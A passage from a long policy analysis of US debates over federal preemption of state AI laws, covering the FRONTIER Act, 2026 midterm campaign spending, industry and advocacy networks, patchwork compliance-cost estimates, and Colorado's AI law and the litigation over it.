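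The sponsors still used the familiar arguments. They said uniform standards would avoid a patchwork of state rules, and Obernolte promised oversight "without undermining American innovation", as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported. The patchwork argument has a better basis for this bill than it did in 2025, because several states have passed laws that regulate the same few companies on the same subjects, and a federal rule would replace them.

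### After the November midterms

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026. On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The revision would make the federal act a minimum standard for state laws instead of a maximum. It would preempt weaker state laws and leave in place those that protect people more.

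This would remove much of what companies hoped to gain from the bill, since the stricter state laws are the ones they want Congress to override. Courts would also have to decide whether a state's law was more protective overall if, for example, it demanded faster incident reports but accepted less detailed audits.

Leading Senate Democrats are asking for regulation rather than preemption. In a public letter, John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked the candidates for majority leader to support outside evaluation of AI and clear rules for holding companies accountable (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He also wanted the Senate to consider banning AI systems from improving themselves without human control. He did not ask for state laws to be overridden. Chris Van Hollen, one of the two candidates, replied with a plan for mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies (Giella, 2026).

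Voters gave them some encouragement. In an exit poll cited in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026), more than half said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the question asked about AI and data centres together, so some of those voters may have been thinking about electricity bills.

Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats, so they would need at least four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. They may find some, since Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had pressed in September for a vote on their own AI bill. A presidential veto is a bigger obstacle, since overriding one takes two-thirds of each chamber. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has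 a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, thinks this could produce a light law that deals with the main concerns. Congress might also pass no law. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the state patchwork to continue, though the new Congress could still pass a federal standard.

### Rivalry with China

The argument about foreign competition predates the AI debate. Drone companies warned that the United States might fall behind, and Google's Chris Urmson named China when he testified about self-driving cars in 2016. The argument became central in the AI debate, where its supporters applied it to national security as well as trade. Thierer told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that too much regulation would hurt the country in "the race for global AI supremacy". Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired that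 committee, feared that if Congress overregulated, "industry moves somewhere else".

The best case for preemption on these grounds is that one state's rules can affect the whole country. If they delayed an important AI model, they might weaken national defence, which is not a state legislature's responsibility.

This depends on whether state rules cause significant delays, and the rivalry itself is not evidence that they do. Guthrie's fear that developers will move also applies to only some rules. If a state regulates the AI products that people use there, a developer cannot avoid the rules by moving, and a Chinese company selling the same product would have to follow them too. China also regulates its own developers. Since 2023, it has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register with the government.

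Rivalry also leaves open how strict a national law should be, since a demanding federal rule could slow companies as much as a demanding state one. Obernolte said that the FRONTIER Act would keep the United States "the global leader in AI", although it would impose audits and let the government suspend a model. Some rules might even help the country compete. For example, the bill would make large developers plan how to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and a rival that stole them could skip much of the work of developing its own.

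### Small developers and interstate training

Writing about the internet, David Post worried that a small website would face every state's laws on its first day. Venture capital firms and Thierer made the same argument about AI start-ups. At a House Judiciary Committee hearing subtitled "A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?", Thierer quoted the warning that "paperwork favors the powerful", because large companies can afford to complete it.

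This is a reasonable objection to laws that apply to every business using AI, as Colorado's original law largely did, but a weaker one to laws on the most advanced models. Few start-ups have spent $1 billion on AI, so most would avoid the FRONTIER Act's audits. States can set similar thresholds, as South Dakota did for online sales tax. The argument therefore supports exemptions at least as well as it supports preemption.

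The claim that AI is interstate by nature recalls Judge Preska's description of the internet in 1997. Obernolte called AI "very clearly an interstate commerce issue", and Thierer objected that California's SB 1047, an advanced-model bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have regulated developers outside the state. Training fits this description better than most activities do. A company trains a model once, often in one data centre, and sells access to it everywhere, so a state law that changes how the company trains the model changes the product for the whole country.

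That gives Congress the power to regulate training and a reason to do so. It does not leave states powerless until Congress acts, because in the pork case the Supreme Court unanimously refused to strike down a state law merely for affecting conduct elsewhere. The claim also has little bearing on how people use a finished model. When an employer in Denver uses AI to choose among local applicants, Colorado can regulate that decision without changing the model for anyone in Texas. The 2025 moratorium would have blocked many state rules on both training and use, while the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause applies only to developers.

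## Which organisations and people carried the arguments?

Any business that sells nationwide would rather deal with one law than fifty, so a drone maker and an AI developer could each complain of a "patchwork" without having heard the other. Better evidence than shared wording that someone carried an argument from one technology to the next would be the same author writing about both, staff moving between the organisations involved, a shared funder, or later texts that copy or cite earlier ones.

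In May 2025 Ned Lamont, the Democratic governor of Connecticut, worried about "a patchwork quilt of regulations" on AI. FAA lawyers had used "patchwork quilt" about drones ten years earlier, but there is no sign that Lamont took it from them. That September Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor of New York, doubted that differing state rules were "a model for inspiring innovation". Three months later she signed her own state's law on advanced AI. Thierer quoted both governors to a House subcommittee as evidence that the worry crossed party lines (*Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, 2025). Governors also have their own reason to make the argument, because they compete for investment.

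### Thierer and the sources he cited

Adam Thierer is the clearest example of someone who carried the arguments from one technology to another. Before he joined the R Street Institute, he worked at the Heritage Foundation, the Cato Institute, the Progress & Freedom Foundation and the Mercatus Center, all of which favour free markets. He wrote about internet regulation for many years. In 2014, the year he published *Permissionless Innovation*, he also co-wrote a Mercatus paper on removing legal obstacles to driverless cars.

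In his 2025 testimony, Thierer argued that Congress should override state AI laws and cited three sources from the 1990s: the Clinton administration's 1997 framework, the Internet Tax Freedom Act and Dan Burk's article in Cato's journal. He quoted Burk's view that a single state "cannot be permitted to dictate to the entire country". The quoted passage does not mention that Burk's argument depended on websites being unable to tell where their customers were. This omission matters more for state laws on using AI than for laws on training it.

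Burk also warned in 1997 that the "lowest common denominator" might prevail online. President Trump used the same phrase about state AI laws in July 2025, and Thierer cited both. The phrase is a common idiom, so Trump's use of it does not show that anyone in the White House had read Burk.

Most of Thierer's other sources were recent, and several came from people on his side of the debate, including articles he had written with Kevin Frazier and two papers from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, one about how the commerce clause limits state AI laws. Citing allies is normal in policy writing, but a legislator who counted the footnotes might overestimate how many people had reached the same conclusion independently.

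Journalists have also traced the 2025 moratorium to Thierer. A news report excerpted in R Street Institute's *How a GOP rift doomed a ban on state AI laws* credits him with proposing it first, and another, in R Street Institute's *In dramatic reversal, Senate kills AI-law moratorium*, likens it to R Street's 2024 proposal. Thierer said he had written none of the House text, so the evidence suggests that the House adopted the idea but not his wording.

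Thierer (2024) told Congress's Joint Economic Committee in June 2024 that he had recently served on the US Chamber of Commerce's commission on AI (*Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*). The Chamber had also taken part in the internet debate. In 1997 it co-sponsored a conference with the law firm Wiley, Rein & Fielding, where Ira Magaziner, who directed the Clinton framework, described the framework as a commitment by government not to act. *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997), the firm's newsletter, told clients that the framework reflected comments from many businesses and trade associations, and that private leadership would let companies have "substantial influence" on federal policy.

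The framework Thierer cites as a precedent was therefore partly a product of earlier lobbying. That makes it weaker as independent support for what business groups want now, though it doesn't make it bad policy.

### People who changed jobs

Frazier works on AI at the University of Texas School of Law and has held fellowships at Cato and the Abundance Institute, a think tank that promotes new technologies. Neil Chilson, who leads the Abundance Institute's work on AI, is a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission. He left years before the Commission proposed, in July 2026, to treat part of Colorado's AI law as preempted, and his former job is not evidence that he was involved.

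David Strickland ran NHTSA from 2010 to 2014. In 2016 he became the spokesman for the Self-Driving Coalition for Safer Streets, which Ford, Google, Lyft, Uber and Volvo had founded to seek national rules for self-driving cars. The coalition later renamed itself the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association. Its chief executive, Jeff Farrah, testified to the Senate in February 2026 and asked for a federal law with compulsory safety cases. The organisation has argued for national rules for ten years, but has become more favourable to binding requirements.

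Michael Kratsios has worked on drones, self-driving cars and AI. In the first Trump administration he helped launch the 2017 drone pilot program and was the government's chief technology officer when it updated its guidance on self-driving cars in 2020. He then became an executive at Scale AI, whose chief executive has made the patchwork argument about AI. In 2025 he returned to the White House to run its science and technology office, which helped write the AI Action Plan.

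These careers let people carry arguments from one job to the next. They do not show who persuaded whom, since people may also move to organisations that already share their views. Kratsios's record is mixed, because the drone program paired companies with state and local governments instead of excluding those governments. Companies also have a good reason to hire former regulators, who know which federal standards prevent a company from selling a safe product.

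### Organisations on each side

Google has made the patchwork argument about AI as well as self-driving cars. Boondoggle quotes Google's complaint about a "chaotic patchwork" of state AI rules. TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies, has made the same complaint. NetChoice, another trade group, makes the argument in lawsuits to block state internet laws.

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) brings state legislators and companies together to write model bills, which the legislators can introduce in their own states. This is the most direct way to reuse text, and it can produce uniform state laws without an act of Congress. ALEC generally defends state authority against the federal government, but one of its model bills would stop cities from setting their own minimum wages.

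The table groups the main organisations by what they mostly want. Some, such as the self-driving association, want a federal law that sets binding national rules.

| Type | For lighter or national rules | For stronger rules or state powers |
|---|---|---|
| Research and advocacy groups | R Street, Cato, Abundance Institute | EPIC, Encode, Secure AI Project |
| Trade groups, unions and professions | Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, NetChoice, Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association | Teamsters, American Association for Justice |
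| Networks of state officials | ALEC | State attorneys general |
| Funders | Founders of Andreessen Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Omidyar Network, Heising-Simons Foundation, Anthropic |
| Political committees | Leading the Future | Public First, Tomorrow Together, Guardrails Alliance |

Belonging to a group on this list doesn't determine what someone will conclude. Brent Skorup of Mercatus, and Snead and Seibler of Heritage, all supported state or local rules for drones. Thierer had also worked at both institutes. Goldsmith and Sykes, who were not opponents of business, wrote their case against the patchwork doctrine at the University of Chicago, a centre of free-market economics. Their work was arguably the most damaging criticism of Preska's ruling.

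### The network on the other side

Supporters of regulation have also moved arguments, staff and money from one dispute to another. EPIC joined the lawsuit against the federal internet indecency law in the 1990s. It later sued the FAA for failing to write privacy rules for drones, and now opposes federal attempts to override state AI laws. The Teamsters have fought driverless trucks in Congress and in court.

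The most detailed account of the newer AI groups is *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy*, from the Washington Examiner, a conservative newspaper. It describes the effort to pass a Utah bill that would have required AI companies to publish plans for public safety and child protection. Encode, which campaigns for AI safety laws, gave $10,000 to Doug Fiefia's campaign on January 14, 2026, shortly before he introduced the bill. Encode then paid for a poll that found wide support, and used the result in mass text messages urging people to contact their representatives.

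The Secure AI Project helped commission polling and hired Greg Curtis, a former Republican speaker of the Utah House, as a lobbyist. Its chief executive, Nick Beckstead, had spent seven years at the main grantmaking organisation of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a major Democratic donor. Encode's policy lead in California had worked for Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote California's SB 53. In 2024 Encode received $125,000 from part of the Omidyar Network, which the billionaire Pierre Omidyar chairs, and $100,000 from the Heising-Simons Foundation.

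This is the same kind of evidence that connects the free-market groups, and it has the same limits. It shows that outside organisations helped a state legislator, but not that he would have opposed the bill without them. The Washington Examiner also counts staff members' pronouns as a sign of their politics, which has no bearing on the merits of the bill. Encode replied that it works with both parties and had supported a law Ted Cruz sponsored against sexual deepfakes.

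Some of these groups' donors can be identified because private foundations must list the grants they make. American charities do not have to name their donors publicly, so it is often hard to tell who pays for a think tank on either side. Comparing only disclosed money could make one network look better funded only because its donors give through foundations.

State attorneys general and trial lawyers have interests of their own. In May 2025, forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against the AI moratorium, which would have taken away laws they enforce. But they also receive complaints from residents and know which laws they use. Trial lawyers earn fees from injury cases that preemption can block, but their clients also lose out if they can no longer sue.

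### Do companies complain selectively?

Pat Garofalo, who writes Boondoggle, charges that companies complain selectively. As part of his evidence, he points out that corporations base themselves in Delaware for its lax transparency rules and in South Dakota for its lack of limits on interest rates. He adds that once Congress has stopped states from regulating, a company can concentrate all of its lobbying on one legislature.

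The Delaware example is weaker than it looks, because a company incorporated there mostly follows Delaware's rules on its internal affairs wherever it does business, rather than fifty states' rules. A South Dakota bank can likewise charge customers in other states the interest its home state allows. These companies consistently want a single rule, but Garofalo is right that they also want to choose it, and that they may prefer a lenient state's rule to a strict national one.

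Ride-hailing is a better test, because Uber and Lyft have asked two levels of government to override rules made by the level below. Austin, Texas, required fingerprint checks for their drivers. The companies spent more than $8 million on a referendum to replace that rule, and both left the city when voters kept it in May 2016. A year later the Texas legislature passed a statewide law that overrode local rules and did not require fingerprints, and both returned. Most states have limited cities' power over ride-hailing in some way.

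There was a reasonable case for a state law, since a driver may cross several city boundaries in one evening and states already license drivers and regulate car insurance. A company could therefore argue, without contradiction, that states should regulate rides and Congress should regulate cars. But the Texas law also removed a safety check that Austin's voters had chosen to keep, so the state changed how strict the rules were as well as who made them.

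In 2026 Uber and Lyft turned to Congress. Short (2026) reports in *Uber and Lyft Want Congress to Let Them Off the Hook* that Representative Vincent Fong, a California Republican, added an amendment to the BUILD America 250 Act, the transport bill that also covers driverless trucks. The amendment would preempt state rules that treat ride-hailing companies as carriers, which are responsible for their drivers' conduct. Passengers could generally hold the company liable only if it had acted criminally or with gross negligence. The House Transportation Committee adopted the amendment 35 to 30.

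Nearly 1,900 survivors of sexual assault asked congressional leaders to remove it, in a letter publicised by the American Association for Justice, the trial lawyers' group. Uber answered that people often sue it for its high insurance coverage, even when they do not allege that it was at fault, and that these lawsuits raise fares. That may be a good reason to change liability law, but it doesn't explain why Congress should make the change, since most rides begin and end in one state. The ride-hailing companies' record supports the charge that they choose the level of government likely to give them the result they want.

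Their opponents do this too. Garofalo favours a national minimum wage, and the revised FRONTIER Act would override state AI laws that are weaker than the federal one. Someone who wants a minimum standard everywhere can defend both positions, just as a company can defend uniform rules for a national market.

### Campaign money in 2025 and 2026

Both sides also spent heavily on elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited money but cannot coordinate with candidates. The super PAC Leading the Future began in August 2025 with around $100 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). It wants light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife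 Anna were among its other biggest donors.

Its method came from the cryptocurrency industry. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes how the crypto committee Fairshake built a large fund to punish candidates who wanted regulation and reward allies in both parties. Andreessen Horowitz funded both campaigns and had been one of Fairshake's largest donors.

Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a non-profit associated with the network, on condition that the money did not go to elections. Anthropic therefore supported the side that wanted more regulation, even though the regulation would cover it.

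The side opposing lighter rules also spent more. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million as of November 6, with $27.9 million for lighter rules and $44.4 million against. Stan cites another tracker's total of $79 million across 68 congressional seats. The trackers count differently, but neither figure suggests that opponents of regulation far outspent the other side.

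The largest contest was a Democratic primary in New York City in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's law on advanced AI, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future may have discouraged other legislators from writing such laws, but it did not replace Bores with a clear opponent of regulation.

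After the primaries, the networks became cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Tomorrow Together, an opposing group that supports regulation of AI and data centres, won all six of its races.

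A committee's win rate is a poor guide to its influence, because the committee can raise it by supporting safe candidates. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The AI committees' results also depended on which party's candidates they supported. Democrats won both chambers that year, and most of the Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost.

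Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes Democratic victories partly to voters' anger about data centres. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, are more cautious about the congressional results, although they work for a group that wants AI regulation. They note that more voters cited other concerns, such as corruption and the cost of living. Someone who votes against a data centre may also have no opinion on whether federal law should override state law.

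### The split of autumn 2026

By then, leading AI companies no longer agreed on regulation. Amodei had been moving towards supporting binding rules for months. His June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. He used the slowness of government as a reason for it to hurry, whereas the Clinton administration had used it as an argument for self-regulation.

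In September Amodei called for companies to slow down the improvement of their models, warning in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both responded favourably, according to Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. This put Altman at some distance from Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president was funding. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

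At the end of November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and government control over the pace of the most advanced work. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause, partly because he feared that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He said Anthropic had already begun to follow parts of the plan voluntarily and presented those steps as a way towards a law.

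*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump on AI, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term describes regulation that serves the companies it is meant to control.

Sacks had already objected in September. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, reports that he asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic". His question about permission is the argument for voluntary restraint, and it has some force against a company that believes its own product is becoming dangerous. Amodei answers that a company that slows down alone loses ground to its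 competitors. A law would apply to those competitors as well.

There are good reasons to suspect Anthropic's motives. Karpf points out that it was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to sell shares to the public, and a slower race could protect its lead. It had also begun working with embedded evaluators, so it would have to change less than a rival without them if the law required them. But a limit on the most advanced models restricts the leading company first, while smaller competitors can catch up. Whether the rules would protect Anthropic depends largely on where Congress sets the threshold.

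Sacks made a more specific complaint about this in October. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces his statement that an "Anthropic-written" bill was circulating in Congress. The bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Sacks thought it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage start-ups, but he accepted that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". On that point, he and Amodei disagreed about which companies a law should cover rather than whether to have one.

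People who want regulation also worry about regulatory capture. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is a fool to say that AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

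## Do differing state laws cost as much as claimed?

How much a patchwork costs depends mainly on whether the state laws conflict, differ only in strictness, or repeat each other. If they conflict, a company must sell different versions of its product or leave a market. If they differ only in strictness, it can follow the strictest law everywhere. If they repeat each other, it does most of the compliance work only once, though it must still check that the laws match and may have to file several reports.

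Suppose 50 states each have a law that, on its own, would cost a company $100,000 to comply with. If the company can reuse none of its compliance work from one state to the next, it pays $5 million. If 80 percent of the work is common to all 50 laws, it pays $80,000 once and $20,000 fifty times, or $1.08 million. In general, if *C* is the cost of complying with one law and a share *s* of the work is common to *n* laws, the total is *C*[*s* + *n*(1 − *s*)].

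A single national law with the same content would cost $100,000, so the patchwork adds $4.9 million in the first case and $980,000 in the second. When the laws are 80 percent alike, multiplying one state's cost by fifty gives a total almost five times too high. But the company still pays nearly eleven times what a national law would cost it, because it pays for the differing 20 percent separately in each state. A large company would hardly notice $1 million, but a small one might not survive it unless the states exempted small businesses.

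### The trillion-dollar privacy estimate

The best-known estimate of the cost of a patchwork comes from a dispute over privacy. *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (Castro, Dascoli and Diebold, 2022) estimated that if all fifty states passed their own privacy laws, those laws would cost out-of-state businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years, including at least $200 billion for small businesses. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that wants Congress to preempt state privacy laws, published the paper.

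They began by counting the privacy restrictions each state had passed between 2003 and 2021, from a list of 15. They then added other states' restrictions, giving more weight to states with more consumer business, since a company in Ohio is likelier to have customers in California than in South Dakota. If *r* is the number of restrictions in a state and *d* is its share of the relevant industries, the score for state *x* is:

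*r*ₓ + the sum of *d*ⱼ*r*ⱼ over every other state *j*

They multiplied this score by a measure of how heavily each industry relies on data. Then they compared the results with each industry's gross operating surplus, roughly what remains of its output after it pays suppliers and workers. An additional restriction was associated with a surplus about 0.39 percent lower.

To project costs, they assumed that states would pass privacy laws as quickly as they had passed data-breach laws, with 32 states acting in the first five years and all 50 within fifteen. They also assumed that three states would have ten restrictions each, eight would have four, and the other 39 would have two. By the fifteenth year, the laws would cost businesses $127 billion a year in their own states and $112 billion a year elsewhere. The $1 trillion figure is the total of the out-of-state costs over ten years.

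The main problem is that the score does not depend on whether the laws differ. If two states both require companies to delete data on request, the second law adds as much to the score as a new requirement would. The estimated cost of fifty identical laws would therefore be the same as that of fifty different laws with the same number of restrictions. The estimate leaves out the worked example's *s*, the share of the work that the laws have in common.

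That share appears to be large. *The State of Privacy* (Johnson, 2026), a later ITIF report, found that the vast majority of broad state privacy laws share common provisions. It also found meaningful differences in definitions, consumer rights and enforcement, and Johnson still considers the patchwork unworkable in the long term. This supports the claim that differences are costly but undermines an estimate that ignores similarities.

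The comparison with a federal law is also weak. The headline of ITIF's press release, *50-State Patchwork of Privacy Laws Could Cost $1 Trillion* (2022), says that a patchwork could cost $1 trillion more than a single federal law. The out-of-state costs equal that difference if a federal law would cost businesses nationwide the same $127 billion a year as their home states' laws, which depends on how strict the federal law is. On ITIF's own figures, a federal law with ten restrictions, like California's, would cost about $310 billion a year, more than the $239 billion total for the patchwork. A federal law with four restrictions would cost about $124 billion a year and save roughly what ITIF claims.

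The estimate therefore mixes the patchwork argument with the innovation-cost argument. Much of the saving would come from giving Californians weaker protection, which some people would regard as a loss. ITIF openly favors a lighter law and recommends that Congress avoid strict limits on how much data companies collect and how long they keep it.

The analysis could also attribute the effects of other differences between states to privacy law. It adjusts for the year, the industry and the size of each state's economy, but not for other lasting differences, and California, which has passed many privacy laws, is unusual in many other ways. The report also treats a fall in operating surplus as an equal fall in GDP. If a company hires a privacy officer, the salary is a real cost that reduces its surplus, but the salary is also part of GDP.

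Castro and colleagues called their result a rough projection and checked it against an official study of California's 2018 privacy law. They estimated that the law would cost California's economy $46 billion a year, which they considered close to the $55 billion a year they took from the study. But the trade group TechNet quotes the study as giving $55 billion for "initial compliance", most of which companies would pay once. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Comments on the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)* puts the study's figures at $55 billion upfront and $16.5 billion more over the following decade, or $71.5 billion in total. Castro and colleagues' estimate would come to $460 billion over ten years, more than six times as much.

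ITIF's figure should be somewhat higher than the official study's, because it includes business that companies lose when they cannot use data freely. The International Center for Law & Economics also argues that the official study underestimated the costs. Even so, a one-time cost of $55 billion is not good evidence for an annual cost of $46 billion. Advocates still use the trillion-dollar figure, and TechNet has cited it in its campaign for a federal privacy law.

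Critics of the argument have not measured the cost either. EPIC's *The Tech Industry Playbook To Pass Weak, Ineffectual State 'Privacy' Laws* (2025) points out that large companies already deal with differing state laws on tax and the environment. It also accuses the industry of creating the patchwork by lobbying states for weak privacy bills. The comparison with tax is reasonable, but a cost that large companies can bear may still be high. And if lobbyists promoted similar bills in many states, as EPIC says, that similarity should make the resulting laws cheaper to comply with.

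### What researchers have measured

Most of these figures are forecasts. California's official study relied heavily on companies' own predictions, and the California Department of Finance (2019) estimated a one-time cost of $50,000 to more than $2 million per business. That range covers only one state's law, so it doesn't show how much additional state laws would add.

Data-breach laws should provide a better test, because every state has had one since 2018 and companies have had years to learn the differences. But measurements of what those differences cost are hard to find. The University of Vermont's *Data Privacy Regulation* (2025), a review of privacy laws and their costs, cites research that found breaches cost $1.04 million more on average at organisations with high levels of noncompliance than at those with low levels. Compliance may have reduced the damage, or well-run organisations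 may be better at both complying and handling breaches. Either way, the figure doesn't show how much it costs companies to comply with fifty separate laws.

Research on new businesses gives the patchwork argument some support. Mallinson and colleagues cite evidence that the number of entrepreneurs rises when regulations vary less from place to place, and add that companies may narrow their innovations when rules are fragmented. But they also think that variety gives companies more places to experiment, which may attract investment. It is therefore plausible that differing state laws discourage market entry, but this evidence does not justify a figure as large as a trillion dollars.

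### Bills, laws and laws that bind developers

The size of the AI patchwork depends on whether people count bills or enacted laws. Thierer's figure for 2024 is 743 bills, while Fu and Phillips-Robins cite 107 enacted laws. Of those laws, they identify only Colorado's as comprehensive and as having significant requirements for AI development.

Most of the other laws were narrow. Twenty-two states banned the use of AI to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Seventeen restricted AI in political advertising or required advertisers to disclose it, and three limited the use of people's voices or likenesses. Sixteen states set up bodies to study AI, and fifteen created programmes to fund research into its use. A company can comply with similar state bans on AI-generated abuse material by following one policy everywhere, and a law that creates a study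 group costs it nothing.

Other counts are higher because researchers define an AI law differently. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) report one state law in 2016 and more than 131 by 2024. They also found that 31 states had set up AI committees and that 18 had published reports, which focused more on AI's benefits than its risks.

States have since passed more demanding laws, including laws on advanced models in California, New York and Illinois. Connecticut's new AI law took effect in October, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. Among other things, it requires employers to state in official layoff notices whether AI was involved. Many of these laws apply to different companies or activities, so a national total would be a poor guide to what any one business has to do.

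In September 2025 Fu and Phillips-Robins concluded that the feared chaos of conflicting state rules "has not materialized". They found that three states were then considering bills on advanced models with largely similar requirements for transparency and whistleblower protection, but warned that some other proposals could create overlapping duties. Several states have now passed laws on advanced models, so the conclusion needs updating, but overlapping laws still cost less to follow than conflicting ones. If three laws share 80 percent of their requirements, the cost in the worked example is $140,000, compared with $100,000 for one national law. That is a real expense, but a small one for companies that spend billions on AI.

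Daniel Castro, who co-wrote the privacy estimate, has since made the patchwork argument about AI. In *Why Objections to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Are Wrong*, he warns of "50 conflicting design rules" but does not estimate their cost. His best example is a state that tries to dictate for everyone how chatbots discuss abortion or race. If one state required an answer that another prohibited, a developer could not give all its users the same product. It might be able to vary the answers by location, but that would be harder if the rules affected how it trained the model. Castro presents this as a possibility and does not name two conflicting laws.

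### Colorado's AI law

Colorado's 2024 law is the strongest case for the patchwork argument in AI, because it placed broad duties on developers who sell nationwide. It covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that play a substantial part in decisions about employment, education, lending, housing, insurance, healthcare, or legal or government services. Developers and the businesses that used their systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination.

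Developers had to document their systems' intended uses, data, risks and testing. If they learned that a system might have caused discrimination, they had 90 days to tell the state attorney general. Businesses that used the systems had to adopt a risk-management policy, carry out regular impact assessments and tell people when AI was a substantial factor in a decision. Someone who was turned down could ask for the reasons, correct wrong data and appeal. Businesses with fewer than 50 employees could avoid some of the duties. Each violation could lead to a fine of up to $20,000.

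Fu and Phillips-Robins explain that courts normally hold the employer or landlord liable for discrimination after it has happened. Colorado did something new by also regulating the software supplier, before anyone had used the system.

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act in May 2024 but asked legislators to amend it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) quotes his warning about a "complex compliance regime". He set up a working group to propose changes. The law was due to take effect in February 2026. Legislators could not agree on amendments in the spring of 2025 or at a special session that August, when they delayed the law until June 30, 2026. More than 100 companies and organisations hired about 150 lobbyists to influence the result.

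xAI sued on April 9, 2026. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, the company argued that the law violated free speech, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague and denied equal protection. Only the commerce claim is close to the patchwork argument, and it became harder to win after the Supreme Court's 2023 pork ruling. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that it objected to an exemption for algorithms meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. That objection would apply equally to a national law with the same exemption.

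The state then agreed to pause enforcement of the law, and a magistrate judge approved the agreement in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) of April 27. The pause lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. It also covers violations of any replacement law passed in the same session.

Polis signed that replacement on May 14, after both houses had passed it by large majorities. The new law dropped the duty of care, the risk-management policies and the impact assessments, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains. Developers must still give their customers technical documentation. Businesses must tell people when an automated tool will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the business must explain it within 30 days, let them correct wrong data and, where commercially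 reasonable, let them have a person reconsider it.

Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, and until 2030 must usually give a business 60 days to fix a problem before taking action. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* objects that the law exempts many industries likely to use these tools and does not let people sue. The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, but Mills reported in October 2026 that the lawsuit was continuing and enforcement was still suspended.

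Because Colorado's original law never took effect, nobody has measured what it would have cost. Its history shows that a state can pass an AI law that its own governor considers too burdensome, and that companies may then face two years of uncertainty. But no other state's law conflicted with it, so the burden came from one state's strictness. Fu and Phillips-Robins argue that a single outlier justifies federal action only if its rule is flawed and likely to become the national standard. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2025, Texas greatly narrowed another before passing it, and Colorado abandoned its own model. Supporters of preemption can reply that Colorado changed course only after heavy lobbying and a federal lawsuit, which small companies could not have organised on their own.

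### Colorado and California compared

California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on January 1, 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's new law. Both cover areas such as lending, hiring and healthcare, but they differ in several ways.

| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Organisations of any size, including non-profits | Businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in yearly revenue |
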